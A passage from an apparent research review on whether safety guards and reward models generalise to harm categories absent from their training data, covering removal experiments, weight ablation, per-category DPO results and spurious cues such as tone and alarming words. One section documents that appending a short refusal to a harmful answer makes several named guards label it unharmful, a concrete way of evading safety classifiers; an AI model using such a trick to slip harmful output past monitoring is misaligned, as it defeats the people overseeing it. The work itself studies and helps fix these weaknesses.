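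Some examples of the deleted topics may also have remained in the training data. The topic counts cover only the synthetic prompts, but the training set also includes about 3,000 harmful prompts from real chats and older collections. One of the printed examples asks the assistant to imagine killing a film star without getting caught. If Islam and Surdeanu deleted examples by topic label, violent prompts like this one probably stayed. Another 7,653 synthetic examples are labeled "other harms" and could include the deleted topics too. Even a perfect deletion would have left closely related topics in place. For example, Islam and Surdeanu did not remove the separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, which has 1,482 training examples.

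The copyright result may look worse than it was, because jailbreaks could account for some of the misses. In the WildGuardMix test set, 22 of the 31 copyright prompts (71%) wrap the request in a jailbreak, compared with 50% to 55% of the prompts on each of the other three topics.

Deleting four topics at once removed about 11,000 of the 43,000 harmful synthetic examples, which lowered the share of harmful prompts in the synthetic data from 57% to 50%. A guard trained on fewer harmful examples is slightly more likely to answer "safe", especially for borderline prompts. Copyright already had the lowest score of the four topics. The experiment had no control run that deleted the same number of harmful examples at random, which would have separated this effect from the effect of losing the topics.

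A topic can have many training examples and still score poorly. Social stereotypes and discrimination had the most training data of the named topics, with 6,343 examples, but the fully trained guard did worse on it than on any other topic. Its F1 of 77.4 corresponds to flagging 48 of 76 prompts, or 63%. By comparison, the guard retrained without the fraud data flagged 80% of the fraud prompts.

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns higher-level signals of unsafe intent rather than memorising topic-specific words. Another of their tests gives this some support. When they hid the three words in each prompt that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, its F1 on WildGuardMix fell from 87.1 to 77.0, which suggests that LEG used those words but could usually classify prompts correctly without them.

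This result could understate or overstate how well a reward model would score a harm it wasn't trained on. A copyright request that LEG rates 45% likely to be harmful counts as a miss, although that score could be good enough for ranking. But LEG can treat every question about free films as suspect, whereas a reward model must distinguish a piracy guide from an answer to the same question that suggests the library, and this experiment doesn't measure that.

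### Noticing and naming a risk that is off the list

*ProGuard* uses taxonomies with some categories deleted and requires a guard model to do more than label items safe or unsafe. If an item is unsafe, the guard must also decide whether any remaining category fits and, if none does, create a name for the missing category.

The training resembles the test. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, the team used reinforcement learning on about 87,000 examples and kept deleting random categories from the list. The category part of the reward is zero if the guard wrongly judges whether the item fits the list. A correct judgement earns 0.5, and up to 0.5 more comes from picking the right category or inventing a good name. To grade a name, a separate model measures how close it is in meaning to a set of synonyms for the true category. If $s$ is the similarity to the closest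 synonym, on a scale where 1 is identical, the graded part is

$$\frac{s-0.7}{2\,(1-0.7)},$$

so a name at 0.85 earns half of the available 0.5 and a name at 0.7 earns nothing. A parallel formula uses the average similarity to all the synonyms, with a cutoff of 0.6, and the guard gets whichever of the two is higher. When human experts compared pairs of invented names, they agreed with this grading more than 80% of the time in every category.

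The three tasks produced very different results on Aegis2.0, a text benchmark:

| Task on Aegis2.0 | ProGuard-7B | Gemini 2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling prompts safe or unsafe (F1) | 83.4 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Judging whether a risk is on the shortened list (F1) | 63.6 | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| Naming the missing category (0 to 100) | 20.3 | 15.8 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o-mini scored highest of the three at flagging unsafe prompts but was nearly useless at naming the missing category. The scales differ, so subtracting one row from another is meaningless, but the ordering holds for all three models. ProGuard-7B was not always the best at naming the category. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, it scored 29.1 and Gemini scored 36.5.

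Flagging is easier because one clue can be enough. A request to get into someone else's account is suspicious whether it counts as hacking, fraud or a privacy violation, and training examples from all three push the guard towards the same label. To classify a risk as off the list, the guard has to rule out every remaining category. To name the risk, it has to generate a category without a list and at the right level of generality. For film piracy, "illegal activity" is too broad and "sharing a streaming password" is too narrow.

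Part of the difficulty comes from the grading. ProGuard's own taxonomy lists fraud and scams separately from financial fraud. If the random draw deletes only fraud and scams, a guard that labels an investment scam as financial fraud gets no credit, though a human moderator might well do the same. The scores in the middle row of the table are also hard to interpret. If half of the test items fall outside the shortened list and "not listed" counts as the positive answer, a guard that always answers "not listed" gets an F1 of about 67. ProGuard-7B scored between 57 and 68 across seven benchmarks. Its lead over the general-purpose models may therefore come partly from a greater tendency to answer "not listed", which its training rewarded.

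ProGuard is weaker evidence on unseen harms than LEG because it removed categories only from the list, not from the training data. The first entry in its taxonomy is copyright, which includes distributing pirated material, so the guard had already trained on piracy when that category was hidden. Low scores for naming the missing category don't imply bad reward scores, but they suggest that a developer who asks a guard what is missing from a harm taxonomy will often get a poor answer, even when the guard correctly flags the content.

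### One mechanism for many harms

Training on fraud might help with violence because language models handle different harms with the same internal mechanism. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for such a mechanism by switching off individual weights. They tested chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, but no models that score responses.

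For each weight $W$ they computed

$$I(W) = W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to write a given harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$. A strongly negative $I$ therefore marks a weight that helps the model write the harmful answer, since removing it makes the loss go up. The team ranked the weights in this way, spared any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and zeroed the rest of the top group. That came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Under attacks that normally get past a model's refusals, the harmfulness of the answers dropped sharply. Zeroing random weights of similar size did not have this effect, nor did zeroing the next weights in the ranking.

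The cross-category test worked like LEG's, except that the team removed weights instead of data. They chose the weights using harmful answers from only one category, such as malware, and then tested the model on another, such as privacy violations. They first excluded any example that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights chosen from malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost all the category pairs showed a similar transfer. The weights chosen from malware and physical harm answers overlapped substantially, while those chosen from a harmful category and from trivia questions had almost no overlap.

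A lesson learned on one harm category would carry over to others if scorers represent harm in the same shared way, but the paper also gives the strongest reason to doubt that they do. After losing the weights, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights behind generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were largely separate. A reward model's job is closer to detecting harm than to generating it, and the cross-category results concern generation. The test categories also leave out copyright, fraud and misinformation, so the study doesn't show whether copyright is an outlier inside the models, as it was for LEG.

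Work by Orgad and colleagues makes the idea more plausible for scorers built on chat models. They examined the open model OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training and found that the weights for harmful generation gradually separated from the rest. After preference training began, the researchers could impair harmful generation without relying on the model's refusals. If safety training gives a model a common mechanism for generating different harms, it may do something similar for judging them, but nobody has shown this yet.

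### Categories with a small share of the training data

Most developers end up with a handful of examples of a harm category rather than none. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports data on this situation. The team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities serve as the score, and training raises the probability of the safe answer relative to the unsafe one. DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, but the team measured how often the trained policy wrote something harmful in each category, rather than how it scored answers.

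They started from three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with the refusals removed, so that safe behaviour had to come from the new training. They sorted the prompts from the training data and three safety benchmarks into eleven harm categories plus "other". The last column below is for their own method, which trains on the pairs in stages, from easy to hard, and uses the policy from each stage as the reference model for the next.

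| Category | Share of training prompts (%) | Harmful answers, standard DPO (%) | Harmful answers, staged training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 | 32.1 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
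| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Policies trained with standard DPO answered harmfully on 29.7% of prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, and on 16.5% of prompts in larger categories. In a typical comparison, economic harm had less than a third of physical harm's share of the training data and about four times its rate of harmful answers.

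This pattern cannot be attributed to share alone, because Kumar and colleagues did not vary how much of a given category the model saw, and the categories also differ in difficulty. Child sexual abuse had the smallest share and produced no harmful answers, while illegal activity made up a quarter of the data and still produced them a fifth of the time. Across the eleven named categories, the rank correlation between a smaller share and a higher rate of harmful answers is only 0.34, but it rises to 0.78 when child sexual abuse is left out, so the strength of the pattern depends heavily on one category. The breakdown also lacks the rates before training, which would show whether the stripped models ever answered those requests.

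The way the team built the dataset also makes the results harder to interpret. From about 93,000 pairs, they kept the 10,931 in which GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe, under rules on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. A campaign leaflet or a piece of amateur legal advice rarely breaks any of those rules, so the filter would tend to remove pairs on such topics. A topic's small share of the dataset may therefore mean that the safety rules cover it poorly, and the same rules also determined which answers the policy learned to avoid.

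The last column is informative because both methods used the same pairs, and therefore the same shares. Staged training cut harmful answers on fraud from 36.2% to 4.5% without extra fraud data, so the pairs already contained most of what the policy needed to decline those requests.

### Does resemblance explain the pattern?

One possible explanation for these results is that a reward model scores a new harm correctly when it resembles the harms in the training data, and fails when the new harm is harmful for a different reason. Violence, fraud and hacking mostly involve hurting or deceiving someone, and this is often clear from the wording of the request. A request to print a novel in full has no such wording, and whether it is harmful depends on who owns the novel and when its author died.

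LEG's word labels fit this reading well. Even with 1,771 copyright examples in its training data, the guard scored an F1 of 47.7 at marking which words made a copyright prompt unsafe, compared with at least 67.6 on every other topic. When it was retrained without those examples, its score fell to 40.4. Since the guard marked these words poorly even after training on copyright, it isn't surprising that examples of violence and fraud don't help it much.

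The DPO results partly agree. After staged training, the named categories with the highest rates of harmful answers were unqualified professional advice (18.7%) and political campaigning (15.0%). Harmful answers in both categories look like ordinary help, because the harm comes from the missing qualification or from how someone will use the text, and the wording shows neither.

Fraud resembles other illegal activity, which made up a quarter of the training prompts, and LEG recognised it without any fraud examples. Yet standard DPO left fraud with a higher rate of harmful answers than malware or adult content. One difference is that LEG had to recognise bad requests while the policies had to avoid fulfilling them, and Orgad and colleagues found that these abilities are separable. The steep drop in fraud's rate under staged training suggests that resemblance makes transfer possible but doesn't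 ensure that ordinary training achieves it. Resemblance to well-covered harms also poorly explains the zero rate for child sexual abuse, since the most similar category in the list, adult sexual content, had a small share of the training prompts and a rate of 19.3%.

Calling copyright a different sort of harm also risks circularity, since that is easy to say after seeing the score. WildGuardMix classifies copyright under privacy, along with leaked company secrets and personal data, and 5,600 training examples on those two topics remained when the copyright examples were removed. Anyone predicting transfer from that taxonomy would have expected the model to do fine on copyright.

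A fair test would define "resembles" beforehand. For a reward model on a frozen base, the products $d_i\cdot\delta$ from the theory would provide that definition, with mostly positive values predicting good transfer. A researcher could compute them for all 14 of Dai and colleagues' categories, record which categories should fail, and then retrain 14 times, leaving out a different category each time.

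## Tests for spurious features: refusals, alarming words and tone

Removing a category shows how often a scorer fails on a new harm, but not what the scorer relied on when it failed. To find that out, researchers change one feature of a text, such as its tone, keep the content the same and check whether the score changes. Most have tested guards on harms that the guards' training data covered. The results show which spurious features scorers learn, but how much those features matter for an unseen harm mostly has to be inferred.

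### Refusals that hide harmful answers

The toy reward model in the theory section could not distinguish refusing from being harmless, because the two coincided in all its training pairs. They also nearly always coincide in real guard data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* counts the labels on answers to harmful prompts in two public training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train.

| Type of answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
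|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled unharmful, and only 114 of the 19,750 in GR-Train are labeled harmful. This is because people who build such datasets tend to collect safe answers from a language model with safety training, which refuses harmful requests, and harmful answers from a model without it.

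A guard that labelled every refusal unharmful and every other answer harmful would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of the GR-Train ones. Its mistakes on WildGuardMix would all be harmless answers that don't refuse, so no example there would train it to label a refusal harmful.

To test whether real guards had learned this rule, the team took 282 harmful answers from the WildGuardMix test set and added a short refusal to each, leaving the original text unchanged. An answer counted as a failure if the guard had labelled it harmful before and at least one of three refusals switched the label to unharmful. Three neutral sentences served as controls, because any added text can change the label of a borderline answer.

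| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal (%) | Flipped by control text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
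| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The figure for WildGuard-7B is worse than it looks because the guard caught only 67% of the harmful answers in their original form. The added refusals therefore hid more than half of the harmful answers it would otherwise have caught. Within a model family, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable.

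Refusals affected the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data hardly more than control text did. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic safe answers, many of which offer other help, explain the danger or change the subject instead of just refusing. In the toy model, training on such examples puts weight on harmlessness itself, so the result fits the theory. It doesn't prove the theory, because the guards also differ in base model and training method, and the team did not retrain one guard on both kinds of data.

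The guards reacted to the meaning of a refusal, not just its vocabulary. For WildGuard-7B, a fragment of one refusal that didn't express refusal on its own flipped no verdicts, a partial refusal flipped 4.6%, and the complete sentence flipped 21.4%. Five of the guards also label whether an answer refuses. When added text changed Qwen3Guard-8B's harm label, it also changed the refusal label only 19% of the time. In most of the other cases, the guard labelled the answer unharmful while still classifying it as complying with a harmful request.

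### Switching off the parts responsible

The same team tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them, leaving out the two Aegis-trained ones. They froze each guard's weights and learned an on-off switch for every attention head and neuron, the small components that make up a language model's layers. For most guards, they learned the switches from 300 cases in which a refusal had flipped the verdict, plus 150 ordinary answers to preserve normal behaviour. They then permanently zeroed the components that this procedure linked to the failures, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

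The repair reduced the mean failure rate across the seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. Before the repair, control text had flipped 4.2% of their verdicts on average. The improvement carried over to BeaverTails, a dataset not used to choose the components, where the mean fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. GuardReasoner-1B remained fairly easy to fool, with 11.7% of its verdicts still flipping on the WildGuardMix test.

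After the repair, average F1 on unaltered answers barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0, but some guards rejected more harmless answers. Going by its reported F1 and recall, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 caught 218 of 282 harmful answers, up from 181, but wrongly rejected 168 of 1,406 harmless ones, up from 79. WildGuard-7B's false rejections rose from 29 to 47. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from making some guards stricter in general, though false rejections barely rose for the larger Qwen and GuardReasoner guards.

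Apologies can mislead LLM judges too. These are general-purpose language models prompted to compare or grade answers, not guards or trained reward models. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologetic wording could change which answer a judge chose as safer, but most judges were robust to added verbosity. Developers also use such judges to select training data, as Kumar and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. A reward model trained on a judge's choices could therefore learn its bias towards apologies.

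### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Alarming words cause many false rejections. XSTest, a benchmark published in 2024, has 250 harmless prompts that contain them, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG, their prompt guard, on three datasets and then tested it on XSTest. They report false alarms and F1 scores, which together determine the share of harmful prompts caught.

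| Training data | False alarms, LEG base (%) | Harmful prompts caught, LEG base (%) | False alarms, LEG large (%) | Harmful prompts caught, LEG large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 22.0 | 81.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6 | 80.0 | 1.6 | 88.5 |
| ToxicChat | 6.8 | 62.0 | 11.2 | 71.5 |

LEG base, the version from the removal experiment, wrongly flagged 100 of the 250 harmless prompts after training on Aegis 2.0 and 14 after training on WildGuardMix. With WildGuardMix it also missed 20 more of the harmful prompts, so flagging less overall could account for some of the difference. That doesn't explain the results for LEG large, which made fewer errors of both kinds with WildGuardMix.

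The training data mattered more than the guard's design. Islam and Surdeanu also trained an otherwise similar guard without LEG's word labels. When trained on Aegis 2.0, this simpler guard had a false alarm rate of 38.8% at the base size, slightly below LEG's, and 33.6% at the large size. When trained on WildGuardMix, its rates were 5.6% and 6.4%, respectively. This is probably because WildGuardMix has more harmless prompts containing frightening words, but the experiment didn't isolate which difference in the data was responsible.

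Guards trained on Aegis 2.0 withstood the added refusals and guards trained on WildGuardMix did not, but training on Aegis 2.0 gave far worse results on alarming words. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different guards, and the first test concerned answers while the second concerned prompts. Still, it suggests that a dataset can be well balanced for one spurious feature and badly unbalanced for another, so a good result on XSTest is weak evidence of how a guard handles refusals.

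Guards can also raise more false alarms as the number of alarming words in a prompt grows. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of several guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. In that attack, someone hides new instructions to a language model inside other text. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, which is only four prompts.

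Two guards, ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the prompts. But the test had only harmless prompts, so a guard that never flags anything would also get a perfect score, and ShieldGemma is the guard that failed to flag the question about the ski lodge.

### Accurate explanations that reward models mark down

A harmless answer sometimes needs alarming words because of its subject. For example, an explanation of why a social media post is offensive often has to name the stereotype the post relies on. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studied such explanations. Unlike the tests so far, it used reward models (ArmoRM and URM, both open).

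Four language models each wrote three explanations for each of 30,899 posts. For the first explanation, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also saw how offensive human annotators had found the post. For the third, it saw in addition which group the annotators thought the post targeted and what stereotype they thought it implied. The team expected readers to find the explanations more faithful to the post when the model had seen more information, and checked this by having crowdworkers rank the explanations for 200 cases.

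| Preference | People, offensive posts (%) | ArmoRM (%) | URM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second explanation over first | 48 | 62 | 58 |
| Third explanation over first | 60 | 49 | 44 |
| Third explanation over second | 59 | 28 | 23 |

The reward models scored an explanation higher when its writer knew that the post was offensive, then lowered the score when the writer also knew the stereotype. People leaned slightly the other way. On posts that annotators had not found offensive, they chose the third explanation, whose writer knew both, over the second 52% of the time. The human sample was small, and the team discarded many ratings for poor quality. A reward model that matched people's preferences would have picked the third explanation far more often than one time in four, even though it isn't the right answer in every case.

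Was the wording to blame? Both models' scores fell as an explanation's sentiment became more negative, with correlations of −0.40 for ArmoRM and −0.43 for URM on the third set of explanations. A correlation leaves room for other causes, such as differences in complexity. Sanitised explanations are more direct evidence, and Vecchi and colleagues found that these earned rewards 37% higher on average. (The size of a percentage change depends on where a reward model's scale has its zero, so the direction is more informative here than the number.)

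To fix this, the team built a new reward model, also called HARM, which keeps ArmoRM's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence and learns new weights for combining them. It has one set of weights for offensive posts and another for inoffensive ones, and mixes the two according to the explanation's scores. HARM scored the third explanation above the second in 79% of comparisons and above the first in 87%.

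That is a stronger preference than people showed, probably because HARM's training pairs for offensive posts always treated the fuller explanation as better. But HARM left ArmoRM unchanged, so ArmoRM's separate scores already contained the information needed to rank these explanations differently.

Safety data usually cover hate speech well, but the reward models seem to have lacked examples of good answers that discuss it frankly. Bai and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their own data, which had no "hostage negotiator" replies.

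### How many points a feature is worth

An audit can also assign a number to each feature, as *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The model has 435 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Its training data included the 160,800 pairs of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released publicly.

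They first had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features. Two were qualities that the training was supposed to instil, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, positive sentiment, refusal and sexually explicit content. They then fitted the rewards with a linear regression,

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, f_\tau(t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_\tau(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts in pair $i$ share, mainly the same conversation up to the last reply. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is then the number of points that a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

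OpenAssistant had also released an earlier version of the model, trained only on question answering, summarisation and instruction following, so Revel and colleagues could compare the coefficients with and without the Anthropic data. Training on that data had the intended effect on harmlessness, whose coefficient rose from −0.85 to 2.09, but eloquence kept more than half of its influence, falling from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward for refusing also grew.

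Even so, the later model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% for the earlier one. In 8% of the pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human choice and the later one did not. Some of this disagreement probably reflects doubtful human choices. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, but in only 34% of those where neither did. GPT-4 Turbo may share some biases with the reward model, though, and the team found that its labels sometimes changed when other language models did the marking.

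To test tone more directly, the team had another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. They analysed only the texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels did not change. Agreement with the human choices dropped from 74% to 71%.

Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the reward model would newly get the pair wrong rose by a factor of 1.13, which would raise a 10% chance to about 11%. This effect is small, and much weaker than the effect of added refusals on WildGuard-7B. But it is in the same direction as Vecchi and colleagues' finding that two larger reward models gave lower scores to explanations with a negative tone.

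### When a scorer has little else to go on

A spurious feature should do the most damage in a category where the scorer has learned nothing about the harm itself, because a learned preference for harmlessness can outweigh the feature. In SEAL's coefficients for the later model, a plain but harmless answer gains 2.09 points for being harmless, while an eloquent but harmful one gains 0.81 for eloquence. The harmless answer leads by 1.28 points, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a predicted preference of 78%.

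Now suppose the question is about watching films for free and the safety data contained nothing on copyright. Eloquence should still add its full 0.81 points, because it looks the same whatever the subject. The reward for harmlessness may carry over only in part, because the model learned it from examples of other harms. If less than 39% of that reward carries over, an eloquent piracy guide outscores a plainly written answer about the library. At 20%, the guide leads by about 0.4 points and the predicted preference for it is 60%.

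The earlier OpenAssistant model is a real example of the extreme case. None of its three training datasets was about safety, so its training left out nearly every harm. The eloquent harmful answer would score 2.25 points higher than the plain harmless one under its coefficients, a predicted preference of 90%. Most of the later improvement came from the harmlessness coefficient, which rose by almost 3 points, while the eloquence coefficient fell by only 0.6.

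This doesn't apply directly to a reward model with one missing category, because that model would still have learned something from the other harms. The coefficients are also averages over many conversations, and the two versions of the model use slightly different ranges of scores.

The tendency to favour easy features may also limit what a reward model learns about harm during training, before it meets a new kind. According to *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), once simple cues such as sensitive keywords have brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to teach a model the more complex signs of harmful intent. The paper studies language models in safety training, not reward models, but a reward model's loss also flattens once it scores the preferred answer well above the other. A reward model that relied on refusal wording for fraud and violence would then have learned less about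 harm in general that it could apply to copyright.

None of these studies tested the inference by removing a category from the training data and measuring a spurious feature's effect before and after. The refusal experiments offer a weak hint, because the team also ran them on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, two test sets from other projects whose harm taxonomies differ from WildGuardMix's. Adding refusals made WildGuard-7B miss 56% of the harmful answers it had originally caught on the WildGuardMix test, 57% on BeaverTails and 65% on Aegis 2.0. For GuardReasoner-8B, though, the share was lower on BeaverTails (13%) than on the WildGuardMix test (21%). The other test sets also cover many of the same harms as WildGuardMix, so they are a poor substitute for an unseen category.

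A spurious feature only affects a ranking if the candidate answers differ in it. If the policy writes the piracy guide and the library answer in the same friendly tone, a reward model that scores friendly answers higher adds the same amount to both. That amount could still raise the guide's score above a filter's threshold.

A spurious feature may also lead to the correct verdict. A scorer with no training examples of animal cruelty could still reject a cruel answer because it mentions beating and blood. This could make the results of a removal experiment look better than they should. It may explain LEG's perfect score on violence after the removal, since violent requests usually contain alarming words.

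## Audits of which harms the datasets and benchmarks cover

Spurious features matter most where a scorer has learned little about the harm itself, so the next step is to check which harms the public data leave out. Harm taxonomies are a first guide to these gaps. Dai and colleagues labelled answers for their cost model with the 14 categories of BeaverTails. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for training guards with 12 core categories, 9 finer ones and an "other" label. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazards, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) maps onto its own shorter list. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) lists the seven categories of harmful requests in HarmBench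 and their sizes.

In the table, "partly" means that the list doesn't name the harm but has a neighbouring or broader category that could include it.

| Kind of harm | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | AILuminate 1.0 | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No | Yes | Yes (intellectual property) | Yes |
| Elections | Partly (controversial topics, politics) | Partly (politics, misinformation, conspiracy) | No | Partly (misinformation) |
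| Specialist advice | No | Yes (unauthorised advice) | Yes | Partly (general harm) |
| Emotional dependence | No | Partly (manipulation) | No | No |
| Weapons of mass harm | Partly (weapons, terrorism) | Partly (guns, illegal weapons) | Yes | Yes (chemical, biological) |
| Harmful actions by agents | No | No | No | No |

Annotators may label a harm inconsistently when the dataset has no category for it. BeaverTails, for example, has no copyright category, but it has one for financial crime, property crime and theft. An annotator who thinks of piracy as theft would mark the film guide from the earlier example unsafe, while another using the same list might mark it safe.

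When none of Aegis 2.0's core categories fitted, annotators chose "other" and then either picked from a set of candidate risks or described the hazard in their own words. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these answers into nine finer categories, one of which covers copyright, trademarks and plagiarism. This is a good way to find gaps in a taxonomy, but it only finds harms that appear in the prompts the team collected.

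Emotional dependence has a clearer place in Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible language model should decline. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) reports that 117 of the prompts belong to a group on harms from the conversation itself, which includes mental health issues and emotional dependence. A scorer that judges one answer at a time may still miss dependence, which usually builds up over many conversations where each answer looks kind.

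The last row is empty because all four lists classify text. Categories such as malware and cybercrime cover a user who asks for harmful code, but not an assistant that deletes someone's files while carrying out an ordinary request. da Cruz Filho and colleagues left out the abuse of code-running tools because their system runs no code. The omission makes sense for a filter on chat prompts, but a scorer trained on the same data to judge agents would have the same gap.

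### What a category name leaves open

A "yes" in the table shows only that somebody thought of the harm, not how many examples there are, what they look like or who labelled them.

Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples, but 16,880 of them are prompts without an answer, so a reward model can't learn about answers directly from about half of the dataset. Of the 17,368 samples with an answer, 5,200 are the synthetic refusals and redirections that may have protected guard models against added refusals. A category with many samples could therefore contain few harmful answers.

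The labels on the answers and the prompts also come from different sources. Human annotators judged whole conversations, with at least three judgements per conversation and about 74% agreement. When they called a conversation unsafe, the user's messages could be the only unsafe part, so three language models voted on whether the answer was harmful too. The models therefore decided the final label for the answers that matter most to a safety scorer, and any kind of harm that all three miss is mislabelled in the data. Annotators could also mark a conversation "needs caution", which a developer may later count as either safe or unsafe.

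da Cruz Filho and colleagues show how thin a category can be even after a wide search. They gathered 24 public datasets, set 5 aside for testing and used the other 19 to train small prompt classifiers, a kind of guard model. The training part holds about 97,000 prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B, an open guard from Meta, labelled them, and 67.9% came out safe. Self-harm was the scarcest unsafe category, with roughly 1,300 prompts, or 1.3% of the total. Ghosh and colleagues had already found self-harm and child sexual abuse poorly represented in WildGuardMix. The two findings overlap, since WildGuardMix is one of the 19 training sets.

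Ghosh and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's preference data and Do-Not-Answer, which are both also in the da Cruz Filho corpus. The nineteen datasets therefore represent fewer than nineteen independent attempts to collect harmful prompts, and a harm that the older sets missed may also be missing from newer ones that reuse their prompts.

The team deliberately left elections and disinformation out of its own list of hazards. AILuminate's 12 hazards don't include elections, and the definition of the extra hazard that would cover them was still changing. The team also dropped 24 election prompts from the test data because there was no category to score them under. The training and test sets are entirely in English. For a scorer trained on this data, self-harm in Portuguese would be a familiar harm in a new setting. WildGuard-7B's performance collapsed on Arabic prompts, which shows how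 badly a scorer can do when the language changes.

### Does a scarce category get worse scores?

The classifier results are broken down by category, but they cover guards that classify prompts, not reward models. A guard's answer counts as correct here only if it assigns the prompt to the right category. DistilBERT is one of the small models trained on Llama Guard's labels.

| Category | Test prompts | F1, Llama Guard 3 8B | F1, DistilBERT |
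|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 73.4 | 64.6 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 51.3 | 48.2 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 41.6 | 30.9 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 38.9 | 36.6 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 38.4 | 32.3 |

Self-harm, the scarcest category in training, is DistilBERT's second best. One reason is that the team gave rare categories more weight in the loss. The weight is

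$$\min\left(12,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{prompts without the label}}{\text{prompts with it}}}\right),$$

so with 1,300 self-harm prompts among 97,000, each one counts about 8.6 times as much as it would otherwise. When the team trained its smallest network without these weights, F1 on self-harm fell from 57.3 to 19.6. That was a single run of each version, but the drop is large. Weighting can make up for scarcity, but not for absence, because a category with no examples has nothing to multiply.

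Detection of harmful advice is weak for a different reason. On the full test set, recall was only about 14%, and the models mostly classified such prompts as safe. da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because a network of 4 million parameters and a guard model of 8 billion fail in the same way. The definition may be part of the reason, since Kumar and colleagues' policies also did badly on unqualified professional advice. But the small models learned from the large guard's labels, so if the guard missed harmful advice, they would learn to miss it too.

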